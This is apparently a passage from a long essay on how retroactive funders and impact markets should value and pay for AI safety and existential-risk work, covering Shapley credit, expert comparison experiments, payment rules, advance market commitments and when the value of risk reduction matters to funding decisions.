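The result also depends on who counts as a separate contributor. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders about a government's vaccination programme lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government consists of ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000. A retro funder would have to stop people from exploiting this. For example, if the repair team reorganised itself as three essential groups, its share of the $1 million would rise from $500,000 to $750,000.

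A full calculation requires knowing what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved. Ten contributors have 1,024 possible combinations, and for existential risk nobody can observe any of the alternatives. As a rough substitute, *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests reducing an estimate of impact in proportion to the number of people or steps the work depended on.

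The Impact Purchase's evaluators did something similar when they gave Habryka a quarter of the credit for the *Harry Potter* parties. They guessed that central organisation had doubled attendance, which made it responsible for half the guests, and then split the credit for that half between Habryka and the local hosts. Shapley values would give the same answer if the hosts could have attracted half the guests by themselves and Habryka could have attracted none by himself.

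### Substitutes for measuring the risk

A funder that can't measure the reduction in risk can count intermediate results, such as research papers, new laws or newly trained researchers. These are easier to verify, but people will produce whatever the funder counts. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of paying $500 for each person educated about rationality, which would encourage teachers to do as little as possible for each student. Some of the best results can't be counted, such as a pandemic that never begins because of successful lobbying. The funder still has to decide how much a paper is worth compared with a law.

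A funder could also publish reference cases. It might offer $500,000 for an insight into AI alignment as important as two earlier ones that it names, and $100,000 for a minor insight. It could also list past grants with the amount it would have paid for each result. The Impact Purchase compares this to buying ketchup. A shopper who already knows that ketchup is worth buying only has to decide whether one bottle is worth 10 cents more than another, which is much easier than working out from first principles how much a bottle would contribute to their long-term goals. However, an unusual project may not resemble any of the reference cases, and investors may avoid it for that reason.

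A funder can also compare finished projects with one another, as the Impact Purchase's evaluators did with their rough dollar figures. Sempere sees an advantage in expressing such comparisons as ratios, because the ratios can stay the same when people change their minds about what matters or how large the future will be. The funder then needs a dollar value for only one project to turn the ratios into payments.

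### How well people compare projects

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) tested whether people can make such comparisons reliably. Six researchers in the effective altruism movement each spent an hour or two judging how many times more valuable one piece of writing was than another. The 15 pieces ranged from a comment on an internet forum to the paper in which Claude Shannon founded information theory.

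The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the items but not on the size of the differences. One researcher valued the top item at about 130,000 times the bottom one, while another put the ratio at about four trillion. Individuals also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers implied, through a series of smaller comparisons, that one item was 400 times as valuable as another, but the same researcher put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. If a retro funder had priced the lesser item at $1,000, it would owe either $400,000 or $33,000 for the better one, depending on which ratio it used.

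In the later experiment, six researchers valued nine grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. Five of them used two methods, comparing grants in pairs and comparing each grant with a common standard. The sixth only compared pairs. In many cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, although each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer.

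The researchers then discussed the grants for an hour, and their new estimates mostly agreed. Sempere considers this weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because people may have deferred to one another. Wide ranges can also overlap even when researchers disagree. On a scale where all the grants together were worth about 100, one researcher's final range for the grant to GovAI's research ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's from minus 16 to 54.

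Ratios work poorly for comparing projects when one of the numbers is negative, as it is here. It makes no sense to say that a harmful project is some number of times as valuable as a good one, and negative values disrupted Sempere's method of averaging. A funder therefore has to decide which projects did harm before comparing the rest.

Ratios also do not set the dollar value of the reference project, which can matter more than anything else. One researcher guessed that a year of Paul Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%. If that means percentage points, it is three basis points, worth $300 million at $100 million per basis point. A different survey, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, asked 50 people with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one extra safety researcher, imagined as a typical graduate of a training programme such as MATS.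 The median answer equated a researcher with $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, though answers varied widely.

Some of the survey's other results are hard to believe. One commenter calculated that respondents valued a 5-point improvement in US government AI policy about as much as $8.1 million for a grantmaker, or 13 academics working on technical AI safety. Another thought the disagreement was mostly about what a 5-point improvement meant. Commenters disagreed even about a unit as concrete as one researcher. One who was familiar with MATS said that adding someone to the programme cost only a fifth to a quarter of the rounded figure of $100,000. A critic replied that the last person admitted is usually worse than the typical graduate, and that others have already paid for much of their training.

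Newer evidence comes from Deep Funding, a project that Vitalik Buterin backed with $200,000 to divide money among the software that the Ethereum cryptocurrency network depends on. AI systems propose how much each piece of software should get, and human jurors compare pairs of software to decide which proposals are most accurate. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors judged the same pair of major Ethereum projects, they chose the same winner 63% of the time, only somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance. They agreed 89% of the time on a more varied set of software, where the differences were larger. Jurors who took longer did not clearly make better judgements.

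Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, which describes a newer tool for collecting these judgements, the median juror said one project was five times as valuable as the other. The values that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Ethereum's main programming language 999 times as valuable as a popular tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other answers, that single comparison gave the language about a quarter of all the money, and the juror had no way to see this effect.

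The newer tool shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project, which they liked, and an AI's opinion on which project is more valuable. When its developer tried using AI to imitate individual jurors, the AI tended to choose whichever option came first and to give round numbers such as five. The developer then told it to follow an existing set of weights at least 90% of the time. If jurors agree more after seeing its advice, that may be because they are all copying the same weights.

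Finding willing experts was harder than building the tool. Buterin publicised it, but only about 20 people completed the process in three months. Sempere's second experiment took roughly three to five hours of work per grant, so a retro funder would also have to pay for its judges' time. The Deep Funding jurors could at least look up what each piece of software did and who used it, but judges of safety research would be comparing reductions in risk that they cannot observe.

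## How much a funder should pay for a success

Even after a retro funder has decided how much good a finished project did and what that good is worth to it in dollars, it may want to pay less than that amount, because the investor and the researchers might have done the work for much less. But if it pays too little, nobody will back the next project.

### Four ways to set the payment

A funder could follow at least four rules:

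- It could repay the project's cost.
- It could pay the cost divided by the chance of success. A $1 million project with a 50% chance would earn $2 million if it succeeded, so investors who backed many such projects would break even.
- It could work out what grant it would have made at the start and divide that by the chance of success.
- It could pay the project's full value to the funder, which is the most it would have paid for a certain success.

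Alexander asked the funders in the 2024 market to start from the grant they would have made in advance. If the Long-Term Future Fund would give $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 for the certificates once the conference succeeds. But investors saw examples based on a project's full value. In Manifund's example of a pandemic model, an investor buys half the certificates for $3,000 and sells them for $9,000, because a foundation pays the full $18,000 it thinks the model is worth.

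Two cases from the 2024 discussion show how much the rules can differ. Alice needs $1 for a project that will certainly do $10 of good by the funder's standards. Bob needs $10 for a project that the funder thinks has a 1% chance of doing $100 of good and a 99% chance of doing none. An investor backs Bob anyway, and the project succeeds.

| Rule | Payment for Alice's project | Payment for Bob's project |
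|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 | $10 |
| Cost ÷ funder's chance | $1 | $1,000 |
| Largest advance grant ÷ funder's chance | $10 | $100 |
| Full value | $10 | $100 |

The last two rows are always equal. The funder would have offered Bob at most $1 in advance, since a 1% chance of $100 is worth $1 on average. Dividing that $1 by 1% gives $100 again.

The answer changes if "advance grant" means what the funder would actually have paid. The funder would have given Alice the $1 she asked for, so her investor would get $1. It would have given Bob nothing, because $1 can't start a $10 project, so his investor would get nothing. Alexander's conference has the same ambiguity. If the Long-Term Future Fund would have paid up to $30,000, full value is $60,000, not $40,000. One participant in the discussion first thought the rule was based on cost, but after considering Bob's case suspected it was incoherent.

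### Whose probability counts

Dividing Bob's cost by the funder's probability gives a payment of $1,000 for $100 of good. Under this rule, the less likely the funder thought a project was to succeed, the more the funder pays if it does. Suppose the 1% estimate was right. Investors would have to back 100 projects like Bob's, at a total cost of $1,000, to get one success. They would break even, but the funder would have spent ten times what the success was worth. A funder who follows this rule therefore needs to cap the payment at the full value of the success.

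Bob's investor presumably thought the chance of success was better than 1%. If the investor put it at 20%, the expected payment for spending $10 is $2 under the cost rule, $20 under full value and $200 if the funder divides the cost by its own 1% estimate. Dividing the cost by the investor's 20% gives a payment of $50 for a success, which is just enough for the investor to break even on average. But the funder can't see what the investor believed, and an investor who claimed to have expected 10% would collect $100 instead.

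If a funder pays the full value of a success, nobody has to estimate the probability of success to set the payment. An investor will back Bob only if they think his chance of success is above 10%, which is also the point at which the project is worth its cost.

Impact Markets' *Chaining Retroactive Funders* works out when an investor would want to take part if the funder divides its own cost by its own probability. The investor's expected return per dollar is:

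(funder's cost ÷ investor's cost) × (investor's chance ÷ funder's chance)

The investor's expected return per dollar has to exceed what they could earn elsewhere, for example 1.1 if the alternative pays 10%. Suppose a charity has succeeded at the same $1 million task ten times out of ten. The funder thinks the next attempt has a 99% chance of success and the investor thinks it has a 99.5% chance, so the expected return is about 1.005. The funder would add a premium of about $10,000 to the cost, but an investor who could earn 10% elsewhere wants $100,000, so there is no deal and an ordinary grant is better.

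If an unknown team needs a $1 million grant, the funder might see a 10% chance of success and the investor 20%. The funder would then pay up to $10 million for a success. At that price, the investor would get back $2 million on average, and would still take part at $6.5 million if the alternative investment returned 30%. An investor without better information can also gain by having lower costs. If the investor already knows the team but the funder would have to spend as much on checking it as on the grant, backing the team would cost the funder twice as much as it would cost the investor.

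Waiting uses up much of this return. Impact Markets calculates that an investor who is right 20% of the time, and who could earn 30% a year elsewhere, could wait eight or nine years for the payment. That seems too long, because the calculation compares the profit from a success with the growth of the money put into a single project. The investor has to pay for five projects to get one success, spending $5 million to receive $10 million. At 30% a year, $5 million becomes $10 million in less than three years, and even at 10% it takes only about seven. A funder who wants to wait a decade for better evidence about a piece of safety research would have to pay much more for the research, but could use the money in the meantime.

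### What full value costs the funder

Under an ordinary grant, the funder pays Alice $1 for work that does $10 of good and has $9 left for other work. If the funder instead promises to pay full value afterward, the first investor to notice Alice pays her $1 and later collects $10, keeping the $9 surplus just for being quick.

One reply in the 2024 discussion was that paying full value for successes doesn't raise a funder's average payment if its probabilities are accurate, because it pays nothing for failures. It would pay $100 for Bob's success and nothing for the 99 similar projects that failed. That averages $1 per project, the most it would have offered each one in advance.

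The arithmetic is right, but funders seldom pay the most they would be willing to. Suppose a funder finds ten projects that cost $1 million each. Half will succeed, and each success is worth $6 million to the funder. It would be willing to grant up to $3 million per project, or $30 million in all, which is also what it would pay for five successes at full value. But ordinary grants would cost only $10 million. By paying full value retrospectively, the funder gives up $20 million of surplus and ends up no better off than if the projects had never existed.

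The loss is smaller if the funder has already had a chance to fund the projects. In the 2024 market, Alexander had already picked out the proposals he thought were clearly good, so investors could profit only by spotting something he had missed. The participant who objected to paying full value answered that Alice could exploit this by writing a deliberately bad proposal, waiting for the funder to reject it, paying the $1 herself and collecting $10. The funder could refuse to pay if it suspected a trick, but honest investors would stop trusting it if it refused often.

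The winnings in that market also had to go to charity. If investors choose charities as well as the funder does, the $20 million still does about as much good as the funder's own marginal grants would have. If they spend it on themselves, the funder's cause loses the money.

### Paying at the average rate

To fix this, another participant proposed that a funder pay for finished projects at its average rate of good per dollar. A funder with a bar of 10 units of good per dollar will fund some work at 10 units, but it also finds grants that produce 11, 12 or even 20. Paying the average rate would give it its usual surplus on finished projects too.

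The foundation with $8 million and three projects spends $2 million at 20 units of good per dollar, $3 million at 12 and $3 million at 10, for an average of 13.25. At the bar of 10, a finished project that did 20 million units of good is worth $2 million to the foundation. If it paid at the average rate instead, it would pay about $1.5 million and keep the other $500,000.

Paying at its average rate would lose the foundation some good projects. A project that does 20 million units of good for $1.8 million produces about 11 units per dollar, which is better than the foundation's last grants, but an investor who expects to be paid only $1.5 million won't fund it. The foundation would save money on cheap projects but miss expensive ones that it should want. It would also have to know its average rate for the type of work in question, which is harder to estimate than what its last grant achieved.

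The same participant suggested repaying investors' costs in full, plus only part of the value above cost. With an even split, Alice's investor would get $5.50 and Bob's would get $55. But someone who thought Bob had a 15% chance of succeeding would expect to get back only $8.25 of the $10 spent and wouldn't invest, even though the project was worth $15 on average. Any rule that pays less than full value discourages some worthwhile projects. The funder has to decide how many of these projects it is willing to lose in order to pay less for the rest.

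### The range in which both sides gain

In Alexander's malaria example, the foundation picks successful projects 25% of the time and the investor 50%, so a success costs the foundation $4 million on average and the investor $2 million. The table shows how different payments would divide the $2 million difference between them.

| Payment for a success | Investor's average profit per project | Foundation's saving per success |
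|---|---|---|
| $1 million (cost) | −$500,000 | Nobody invests |
| $2 million (cost ÷ investor's chance) | $0 | $2 million |
| $3 million | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $4 million (cost ÷ foundation's chance) | $1 million | $0 |
| $5 million (benefit to Senegal) | $1.5 million | −$1 million |

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander leaves the foundation and the investor to negotiate a price between $2 million and $4 million. A success does $5 million of good for people in Senegal, but it is worth only $4 million to the foundation, which can always get another by making four more grants. This assumes, as Alexander does, that the number of such projects is unlimited. If the investor had found the only remaining team, the most the foundation should pay would depend on what else it could do with the money.

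The same reasoning gives a range for any project:

- The lowest workable price is the cost divided by the investor's chance of success.
- The highest is the cost divided by the funder's chance or the full value, whichever is less.

If an investor expects Bob to have a 20% chance of success, the range for his project is $50 to $100. For Alice, both limits are $1, so the funder loses nothing by giving her an ordinary grant. Some projects have no range. At $100 million per basis point, the safety project in the running example is worth $1 million to the funder and costs $1 million. If there was any chance of failure, an investor would have needed more than $1 million for a success, which is more than the funder should have been willing to pay.

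### Who gets the surplus

If the price is above the bottom of the range, someone keeps the difference. Suppose everyone knows that a $1 million malaria project will earn $5 million, and its founders sell 10,000 shares at $100 each. The first buyers could immediately resell them for up to $499 each. If the founders auction the shares instead, they can keep the surplus, as company founders do. That would attract talented people to charity, but Alexander notes that if founders generally kept half of their certificates and sold them later, every project would cost funders twice as much.

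Alexander sketched a way for the funder to keep most of the surplus by having investors compete to accept a smaller share. For example, if one investor offers the full $1 million for 25% of the certificates and another offers it for 21%, the second wins and later receives 21% of $5 million, or $1.05 million. The founders keep the other 79% as a mark of credit, and funders agree among themselves not to buy it.

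If investors think a project has only a 50% chance of success, none will bid for less than 40%, and the funder will pay about $2 million for a success. The auction finds the bottom of the range without anyone having to reveal a probability. But it needs several investors who understand the project. Founders also have little reason to hold out for a better bid if they don't profit from the remaining 79%. Alexander suggested paying them 1% of what that share would have been worth, about $40,000 here, and admitted that the scheme was a hack.

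### Why economists recommend paying more than cost

Repaying costs leaves investors with losses, but its more basic flaw is that it ties payment to spending. The funder has to check the accounts, and a team that does the same work for half the money earns half as much. According to Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), a major advantage of a prize is that the funder doesn't have to estimate what the research will cost or how best to do it. People who know their own methods can decide whether the prize is worth pursuing.

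*Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* (Shavell and van Ypersele, 1998) considers how much a government should pay an inventor for an invention that anyone can then use. In the model, an inventor can raise the chance of success by spending more on research, and does so until another dollar would add less than a dollar to the expected reward. The inventor spends the right amount for society if the reward equals the invention's full social benefit. A smaller reward leads to too little research, and a larger one to too much.

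Suppose a success is worth $5 million and every $690,000 that a team spends halves its chance of failure.

| Reward for success | Team spends | Chance of success | Average gain to society | Average gain to whoever pays the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $690,000 | 50% | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| $5 million | $1.6 million | 80% | $2.4 million | $0 |
| $10 million | $2.3 million | 90% | $2.2 million | −$4.5 million |

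A reward of $5 million is best for society, but about $2.2 million is best for the payer. The amounts differ because the model treats the reward as a transfer between people, so society as a whole loses nothing, whereas a retro funder gives up the good its next-best grant would have done. The economic argument for paying full value is therefore strong only if the funder values investors' profits as much as its own cause.

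Shavell and van Ypersele also find that when the government doesn't know how valuable an invention is, the best it can do is pay the average value. If half of all inventions are worth $2 million and half $8 million, it pays $5 million for each, which leads to too much work on the less valuable ones and too little on the more valuable ones. In the 19th century, John Stuart Mill preferred patents to rewards because a patent earns more when the invention is more useful, without any official having to judge its usefulness. Nobody can sell a lower risk of extinction to the public, so safety researchers have no such alternative to rewards.

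A single reward for success also gives the best teams more than they need. The economists Sayed and Snyder point out that paying for success attracts teams that are likely to succeed, but lets them profit from both their low costs and their good odds. If the reward is $4 million, a team that needs $1 million for a 20% chance of success stays out, because it would need a $5 million reward to break even. A team that needs $1 million for a 50% chance would have accepted a $2 million reward, and one that needs $500,000 for the same chance would have accepted $1 million. The funder pays either of these two teams $4 million if it succeeds, because it can't tell them apart.

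### When underpaying is the worse mistake

A funder who doesn't know the lowest price people will accept risks either paying too much or getting nothing. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) show in *Advance Market Commitments* how to weigh these risks, using the example of a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up what manufacturers would earn by supplying poor countries. In return, manufacturers had to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years.

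Some activists complained that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. The economists, who had helped design the scheme, reply that the relevant figure is the lowest price at which companies would take part. That price could be higher than the production cost if, for instance, a company feared that selling cheaply to poor countries would lead richer ones to demand discounts.

If the donors had offered $2 instead, they would have saved $1.50 on each dose to spend on other health programmes, but the manufacturers might have refused. A dose saves about 0.063 healthy years, so a refusal would have been a great loss unless the donors had something nearly as good to buy. The table gives the highest risk of refusal at which $2 would still have been the better offer. The last row applies the same formula to the $100 that Coefficient Giving now expects to pay for a healthy year.

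| Cost of saving a healthy year in another way | Highest acceptable risk of refusal |
|---|---|
| $4,914 | 0.5% |
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25% |
| $100 | 55% |

Donors with poor alternatives should have offered $3.50 even if an offer of $2 had only a 1% or 2% chance of being refused. Donors who could buy healthy years elsewhere for $100 should have offered $2 unless it was more likely than not to be refused.

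Two manufacturers joined at $3.50 and stayed when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one of them would probably have accepted less. A third company later planned to charge $2. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the pneumococcal vaccine has saved 700,000 lives, but they can't say how many of those people would have died without the commitment. As a partial test, they compare it with a rotavirus vaccine that had donor support but no such commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer children would have received it.

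The same test applies to a retro funder:

highest acceptable risk = money saved by the lower offer ÷ surplus at the lower offer

If a success is worth $10 million to the funder, cutting the payment from $3 million to $2 million saves $1 million but puts an $8 million surplus at risk. The cut makes sense only if the chance that investors will walk away is below 12.5%. If the success is worth $4 million, the funder can accept a risk of up to 50% for the same cut. The funder should therefore be generous when a project is worth far more to it than it costs, and bargain harder when value and cost are close.

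### Promising a price before the work begins

After a project has succeeded, the investor has already spent the money and will accept almost any offer. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model the same problem between a donor and a vaccine maker. If the maker expects the donor to bargain after the factory is built, it will invest too little. The donor can prevent this by making a binding promise beforehand.

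Impact markets have mostly lacked such a promise. In 2024, each funder could wait until investors had paid before choosing how to value projects. One participant concluded that there was no mechanism at all and that some investors would feel misled. Astral Codex Ten notes that a foundation might reward the employee who sets the payment if they keep costs down, but not penalise them if they discourage future investors. As a partial remedy, Alexander suggested that a funder could quote prices to investors who called to ask, for example by promising $500 for every endangered leopard saved.

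Alexander did announce one firm rule in Astral Codex Ten. To avoid making many tiny payments, he would not buy certificates that he valued at less than half their starting price. If investors paid $50,000 for all of a project's certificates and he valued them at $24,000, they would get nothing. So investors had to treat a modest success as a failure when deciding what to fund.

Governments have more experience with promising prices for results. Some pay a provider only if, for example, the homeless people it helps stay in stable housing. The Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at Oxford, advises governments to treat the value of the result as the maximum price and the cost of achieving it as the minimum, then set a price in between. A government can announce the maximum and let providers bid below it if there are many of them, but with only one it has to start from the cost and negotiate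 upwards. The Lab warns that paying too little can be as damaging as paying too much, because good providers may not bid and those that do may help only the easiest cases.

The guide also explains how the timing of payment affects the price. If a provider needs six months to house someone and gets paid only after that person has stayed housed for a year, it has to cover 18 months of costs. An additional payment at six months would reduce its borrowing, but the government would then be paying for some people who soon return to the street. A retro funder could likewise pay part of the money when a team publishes its research and the rest after others have tested it. This would save investors some of the cost of waiting, but the funder would sometimes pay for research that turned out to be useless.

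Governments should also pay less for results that might have happened anyway. If there was a 30% chance that someone else would have done Alice's project, its expected value falls from $10 to $7, and the maximum payment should fall accordingly.

According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, funders have often used rough rules to size such rewards, and have sometimes matched them to the revenue of comparable commercial products. The center now offers a calculator that starts from costs, risks and timelines instead. This approach should suit safety research better, since a lower risk of extinction has no commercial equivalent.

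### Paying social value from a real budget

All of these prices are limited by what a success is worth to the funder. Paying its full social value would remove that limit. The safety project in the running example cost $1 million and is worth about $13 billion to people now alive. Around 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund gave away $1 million to $5 million a year. At the higher rate, it would need 2,600 years to pay for this success. Coefficient Giving would need 13 years of its expected 2026 budget, and all the main AI safety funders together would need seven years. If a basis point of risk reduction continued to cost $100 million, the same $13 billion could buy 130 basis points instead of a hundredth of one.

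Such a reward would also attract the wrong projects. A $1 million project would break even on average if it had a one-in-13,000 chance of success, so investors would have reason to fund almost anything, including projects that might do harm. Shavell and van Ypersele assume a single inventor but mention that a race between several can lead to too much spending, even when the reward equals the benefit to society.

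A fund that promised to pay the social value of successes would in practice have to divide its budget among them. Alexander describes a funder who sets aside $1 million for prizes. If investors buy $1 million of certificates, they break even on average, but if they buy $10 million, they get back ten cents on the dollar. Early investors could not know which would happen. Sayed and Snyder find that a shared prize fund is the cheapest reward for a funder to finance, but it shifts this risk to investors, who may decide not to invest.

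The fund could also promise a fixed fraction of social value. The Soviet Union paid inventors between 0.5% and 17% of the savings from their inventions, up to a ceiling. But even 0.5% of a social value of $13 billion is $65 million, more than a decade of the Long-Term Future Fund's spending. A funder who can buy risk reduction at $100 million per basis point should pay no more than 1/13,000 of the social value, or $1 million, which is what the project is worth to that funder.

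A government is in a different position because it can tax the people who benefit. If it raised $13 billion by taxing everyone in proportion to what they would be willing to pay for the project, the investor would collect $13 billion for spending $1 million, and everyone else would be as well off as without the project. If other teams would have done the same work for $2 million, the government should pay $2 million and leave the rest with taxpayers.

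## Which decisions depend on the true value

In the 2024 discussion, Rachel Weinberg, who helped build Manifund's website, suggested that "true value" could mean the ideal market price. Another participant dismissed the idea as "~never decision-relevant and not a useful concept".

### The sceptic's argument

The sceptic gave no reasons. A reconstruction that fits the rest of the discussion might be:

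1. A funder has a fixed budget and has to choose among projects.
2. To choose well, it needs to know only how much good each project does compared with the others, and its own funding bar.
3. The ideal market price changes neither of these.
4. So learning the ideal market price would not change the funder's choice.

The charity evaluator SoGive had a similar problem when it looked for a standard for judging work on existential risk. In *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, it first multiplied the number of lives at stake by £5,000, its usual standard for the cost of saving a life. By that method, a basis point of risk reduction was worth £4 billion if only people now alive count. If humanity has a vast future, it was worth £25 followed by 54 zeros, far more than all the money in the world, which is perhaps £10 trillion to £100 trillion. Practically every project would pass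 a test based on the larger figure, so the test would not help anyone choose between them. SoGive tentatively used the median of the 2021 guesses instead.

Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* describes three ways to value a reduction in risk: comparing it with health charities, using the price of the cheapest basis point, and multiplying the lives at stake by what people would pay to live longer. Sempere links the first two to donors' decisions but names no decision that depends on the third, so the paper also gives the sceptic some support.

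The argument's weak point is its first premise. Foundations have roughly fixed budgets, but a government can raise taxes, a regulator may not hand out money at all, and a student choosing a career is deciding how to spend years of work. Each of these decisions may depend on a different value. One test of how much a value matters is whether the choice would change if the value were wrong by a factor of ten.

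### Ranking grants

Suppose a funder can support three safety projects, which reduce existential risk at a cost of $30 million, $80 million and $400 million per basis point. If it will pay at most $100 million per basis point, it should fund the first two. The social value of a basis point doesn't affect this choice. If a basis point were worth $13 trillion to people now alive instead of $1.3 trillion, all three projects would be ten times as valuable, and the funder would still choose the same two.

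Other tenfold errors would change what gets funded. If the first project really costs $300 million per basis point, the funder should reject it. If the right bar is $10 million, the funder should reject all three projects, and if it is $1 billion, the funder should fund all three. The sceptic is right about this decision, but the funder still needs good estimates of each project's effect and of what its own last dollar buys.

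A participant in the 2024 discussion described a market for new global health charities that would work the same way. After five years, funders would compare each new charity with those GiveWell already recommends, and investors in any that did better would win extra money to give away. To choose the winners, funders would only need to know which charities did more good per dollar.

Comparing different causes is harder. At $100 million per basis point, safety work prevents an expected death among people now alive for $125, far less than the $5,000 that a good health charity needs. If the true cost were ten times higher, at $1,250, safety work would still be cheaper. But at Cotra's conservative $20 billion per basis point, the cost is $25,000, five times the health charity's. A donor who also counts future people might still choose safety work if future people have more than four times as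 much at stake as people now alive. When safety work is expensive, the choice can therefore depend on whether the donor counts future people, but the donor still only needs to compare present and future lives, not put a dollar value on either.

### Setting a retrospective payment

The funder's value also sets the most it should pay retroactively. If the funder could really buy a basis point elsewhere for $10 million rather than $100 million, it should pay at most $100,000 for the project in the running example, rather than $1 million. A tenfold error in social value would not change this maximum.

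But investors need to know which value the funder will use. If a $1 million project has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, an investor who expects to be paid the full $13 billion if it succeeds should be willing to spend up to $13 million, while one who expects $1 million should spend no more than $1,000. In 2024, a participant who had discussed the scheme at length with Alexander worried more about the investors than the funders, because the investors seemed to be taking extra risk without extra pay.

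Manifund strongly recommended that funders write down how they would value projects and how much they expected to pay, which would protect investors from this mistake. A funder that promises to pay for "impact" should at least say that the word doesn't mean social value, so even a sceptic has a reason to understand the concept.

### Spending now or later

A commenter on SoGive's post asked why a donor would need a threshold, since they could give to the best projects first until the money ran out. The reply was that a donor doesn't have to spend everything this year, and if too few projects meet the threshold, they can save the money in the hope of finding better ones.

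Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches donation opportunities in AI safety, thinks donors underrate waiting. He thinks few opportunities are even a fifth as good as the best, because information about good ones spreads poorly. He says almost all of his friends regret their past donations and wish they had saved the money until they knew more. He advises donors to invest for a high return while they wait.

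Suppose a donor can reduce risk today at $100 million per basis point, so $1 million buys a hundredth of a basis point. If the donor waits a year, earns 10% and finds a project five times as good, the money will buy 5.5 times as much risk reduction, mostly because the project is better. But the price could also rise. Stein-Perlman hopes that people from Anthropic will fund all the great charities once they can sell their shares, and later donors would then have to look harder for good projects. If the price rose to $1 billion per basis point, the donor's $1.1 million would buy only about a ninth of what $1 million buys today.

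The choice therefore depends on the funder's value now compared with its value later, and a tenfold error in the forecast could easily reverse it. A donor who waits would also lose the chance to help if the catastrophe came first. Social value doesn't affect the choice, because a basis point of risk reduction is worth the same multiple of the donor's dollars in both years unless the number of people at risk or their incomes change.

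### Choosing a career

Someone who wants to reduce existential risk can often choose between doing safety research and earning money to donate. Stein-Perlman measures both in marginal dollars donated to the field. In a comment on another website, Stein-Perlman guesses that a year of work by all AI safety nonprofits is worth about 50 billion of these dollars. By that estimate, a researcher who accounts for 1/5,000 of that work contributes as much as someone who donates $10 million a year.

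On that estimate, an engineer who could donate $500,000 a year should do research instead if they would be that good at it. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, their research would be worth $1 million a year, twice the donation. For someone a tenth as productive, the same error would mean their research was worth only $100,000 a year, and donating would be better. The social value of reducing the risk doesn't affect this choice either, because both options reduce the same risk.

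The $50 billion is a bold guess. Since the main funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, it implies that the field's average dollar does about 27 times as much good as its last dollar. The median answer in the survey of people with alignment experience was far lower, with an extra researcher worth the same as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. Part of the gap may arise because the survey asked about a typical graduate of a training programme, while Stein-Perlman is interested in "work by great people" and warns that newcomers tend to add much less than average.

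In Weinberg's ideal market, salaries would make such estimates unnecessary. The idea is a useful warning against choosing a career by real salaries, but the engineer can't get a number from it.

### Deciding how much a government should spend

The best counterexample to the sceptic's view is a government that can increase its budget. Unlike a foundation, which stops when its money runs out, the government has to decide when to stop spending, so it needs to know what reducing the risk by another basis point is worth to the public.

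Jones guesses that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Suppose the risk is 5%, or 500 basis points, and the US government has already spent $100 billion in total. Another $1 billion would remove 0.05 basis points, so the next full basis point would cost $20 billion. Americans would pay $340 billion for it, so the government should continue. Because the cost of the next basis point rises in proportion to total spending, the point at which to stop depends directly on social value:

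| Value of a basis point to Americans | Total spending at which to stop |
|---|---|
| $34 billion | $170 billion |
| $340 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| $3.4 trillion | $17 trillion |

A tenfold error in social value leads to a tenfold error in the budget. (The last row is only a rough guide, since people who had given up so much would value each remaining dollar more.) Using the funder's value instead would make the budget far too small. A government that refused to pay more than $100 million per basis point would stop at $500 million, less than philanthropists gave in 2025.

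The sceptic could reply that a government still needs only the marginal value at the level of spending it can reach. Suppose Congress will approve no more than $20 billion, and at that level another basis point of risk reduction would cost $4 billion. The government should then spend the full $20 billion whether a basis point is worth $34 billion, $340 billion or $3.4 trillion. Much like a foundation, a government that can raise only a little money doesn't have to know the ideal budget or put a price on human survival.

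This reply works as long as the limit is far below the point at which the government should stop. The government still needs an estimate of social value, but a rough one will do, because it only has to know that a basis point is worth more than $4 billion to the public. The sceptic has a stronger case about the ideal market price, since a government can compare costs with what people would pay without asking what researchers would earn in a perfect market.

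A rough estimate of the value is not always enough, because the first dollar spent may achieve very little. Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but the best amount was zero in about a third of Jones's simulations. When a government is close to the threshold between spending nothing and spending something, a tenfold error in the value can change the conclusion about whether it should spend anything.

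### The central planner

Participants in the 2021 discussion also confused these two kinds of decision. Linch, the researcher who asked how much the effective altruism movement should pay for a basis point, called the question "potentially extremely decision-relevant" for organisations that set research priorities. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at about one in 1,000 this century, or ten basis points. If a basis point is worth $100 million to the movement, removing all of that risk is worth $1 billion, and a $3 billion programme to do so would cost too much. If a basis point is worth $1 billion, removing the risk is worth $10 billion, far more than the programme would cost.

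Linch was then puzzled by Cotra's estimate of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point, because it was far above what the next grant seemed to cost. Linch wrote that, by the standard economic argument, anyone who values the world at $200 trillion should keep spending until a basis point costs $20 billion.

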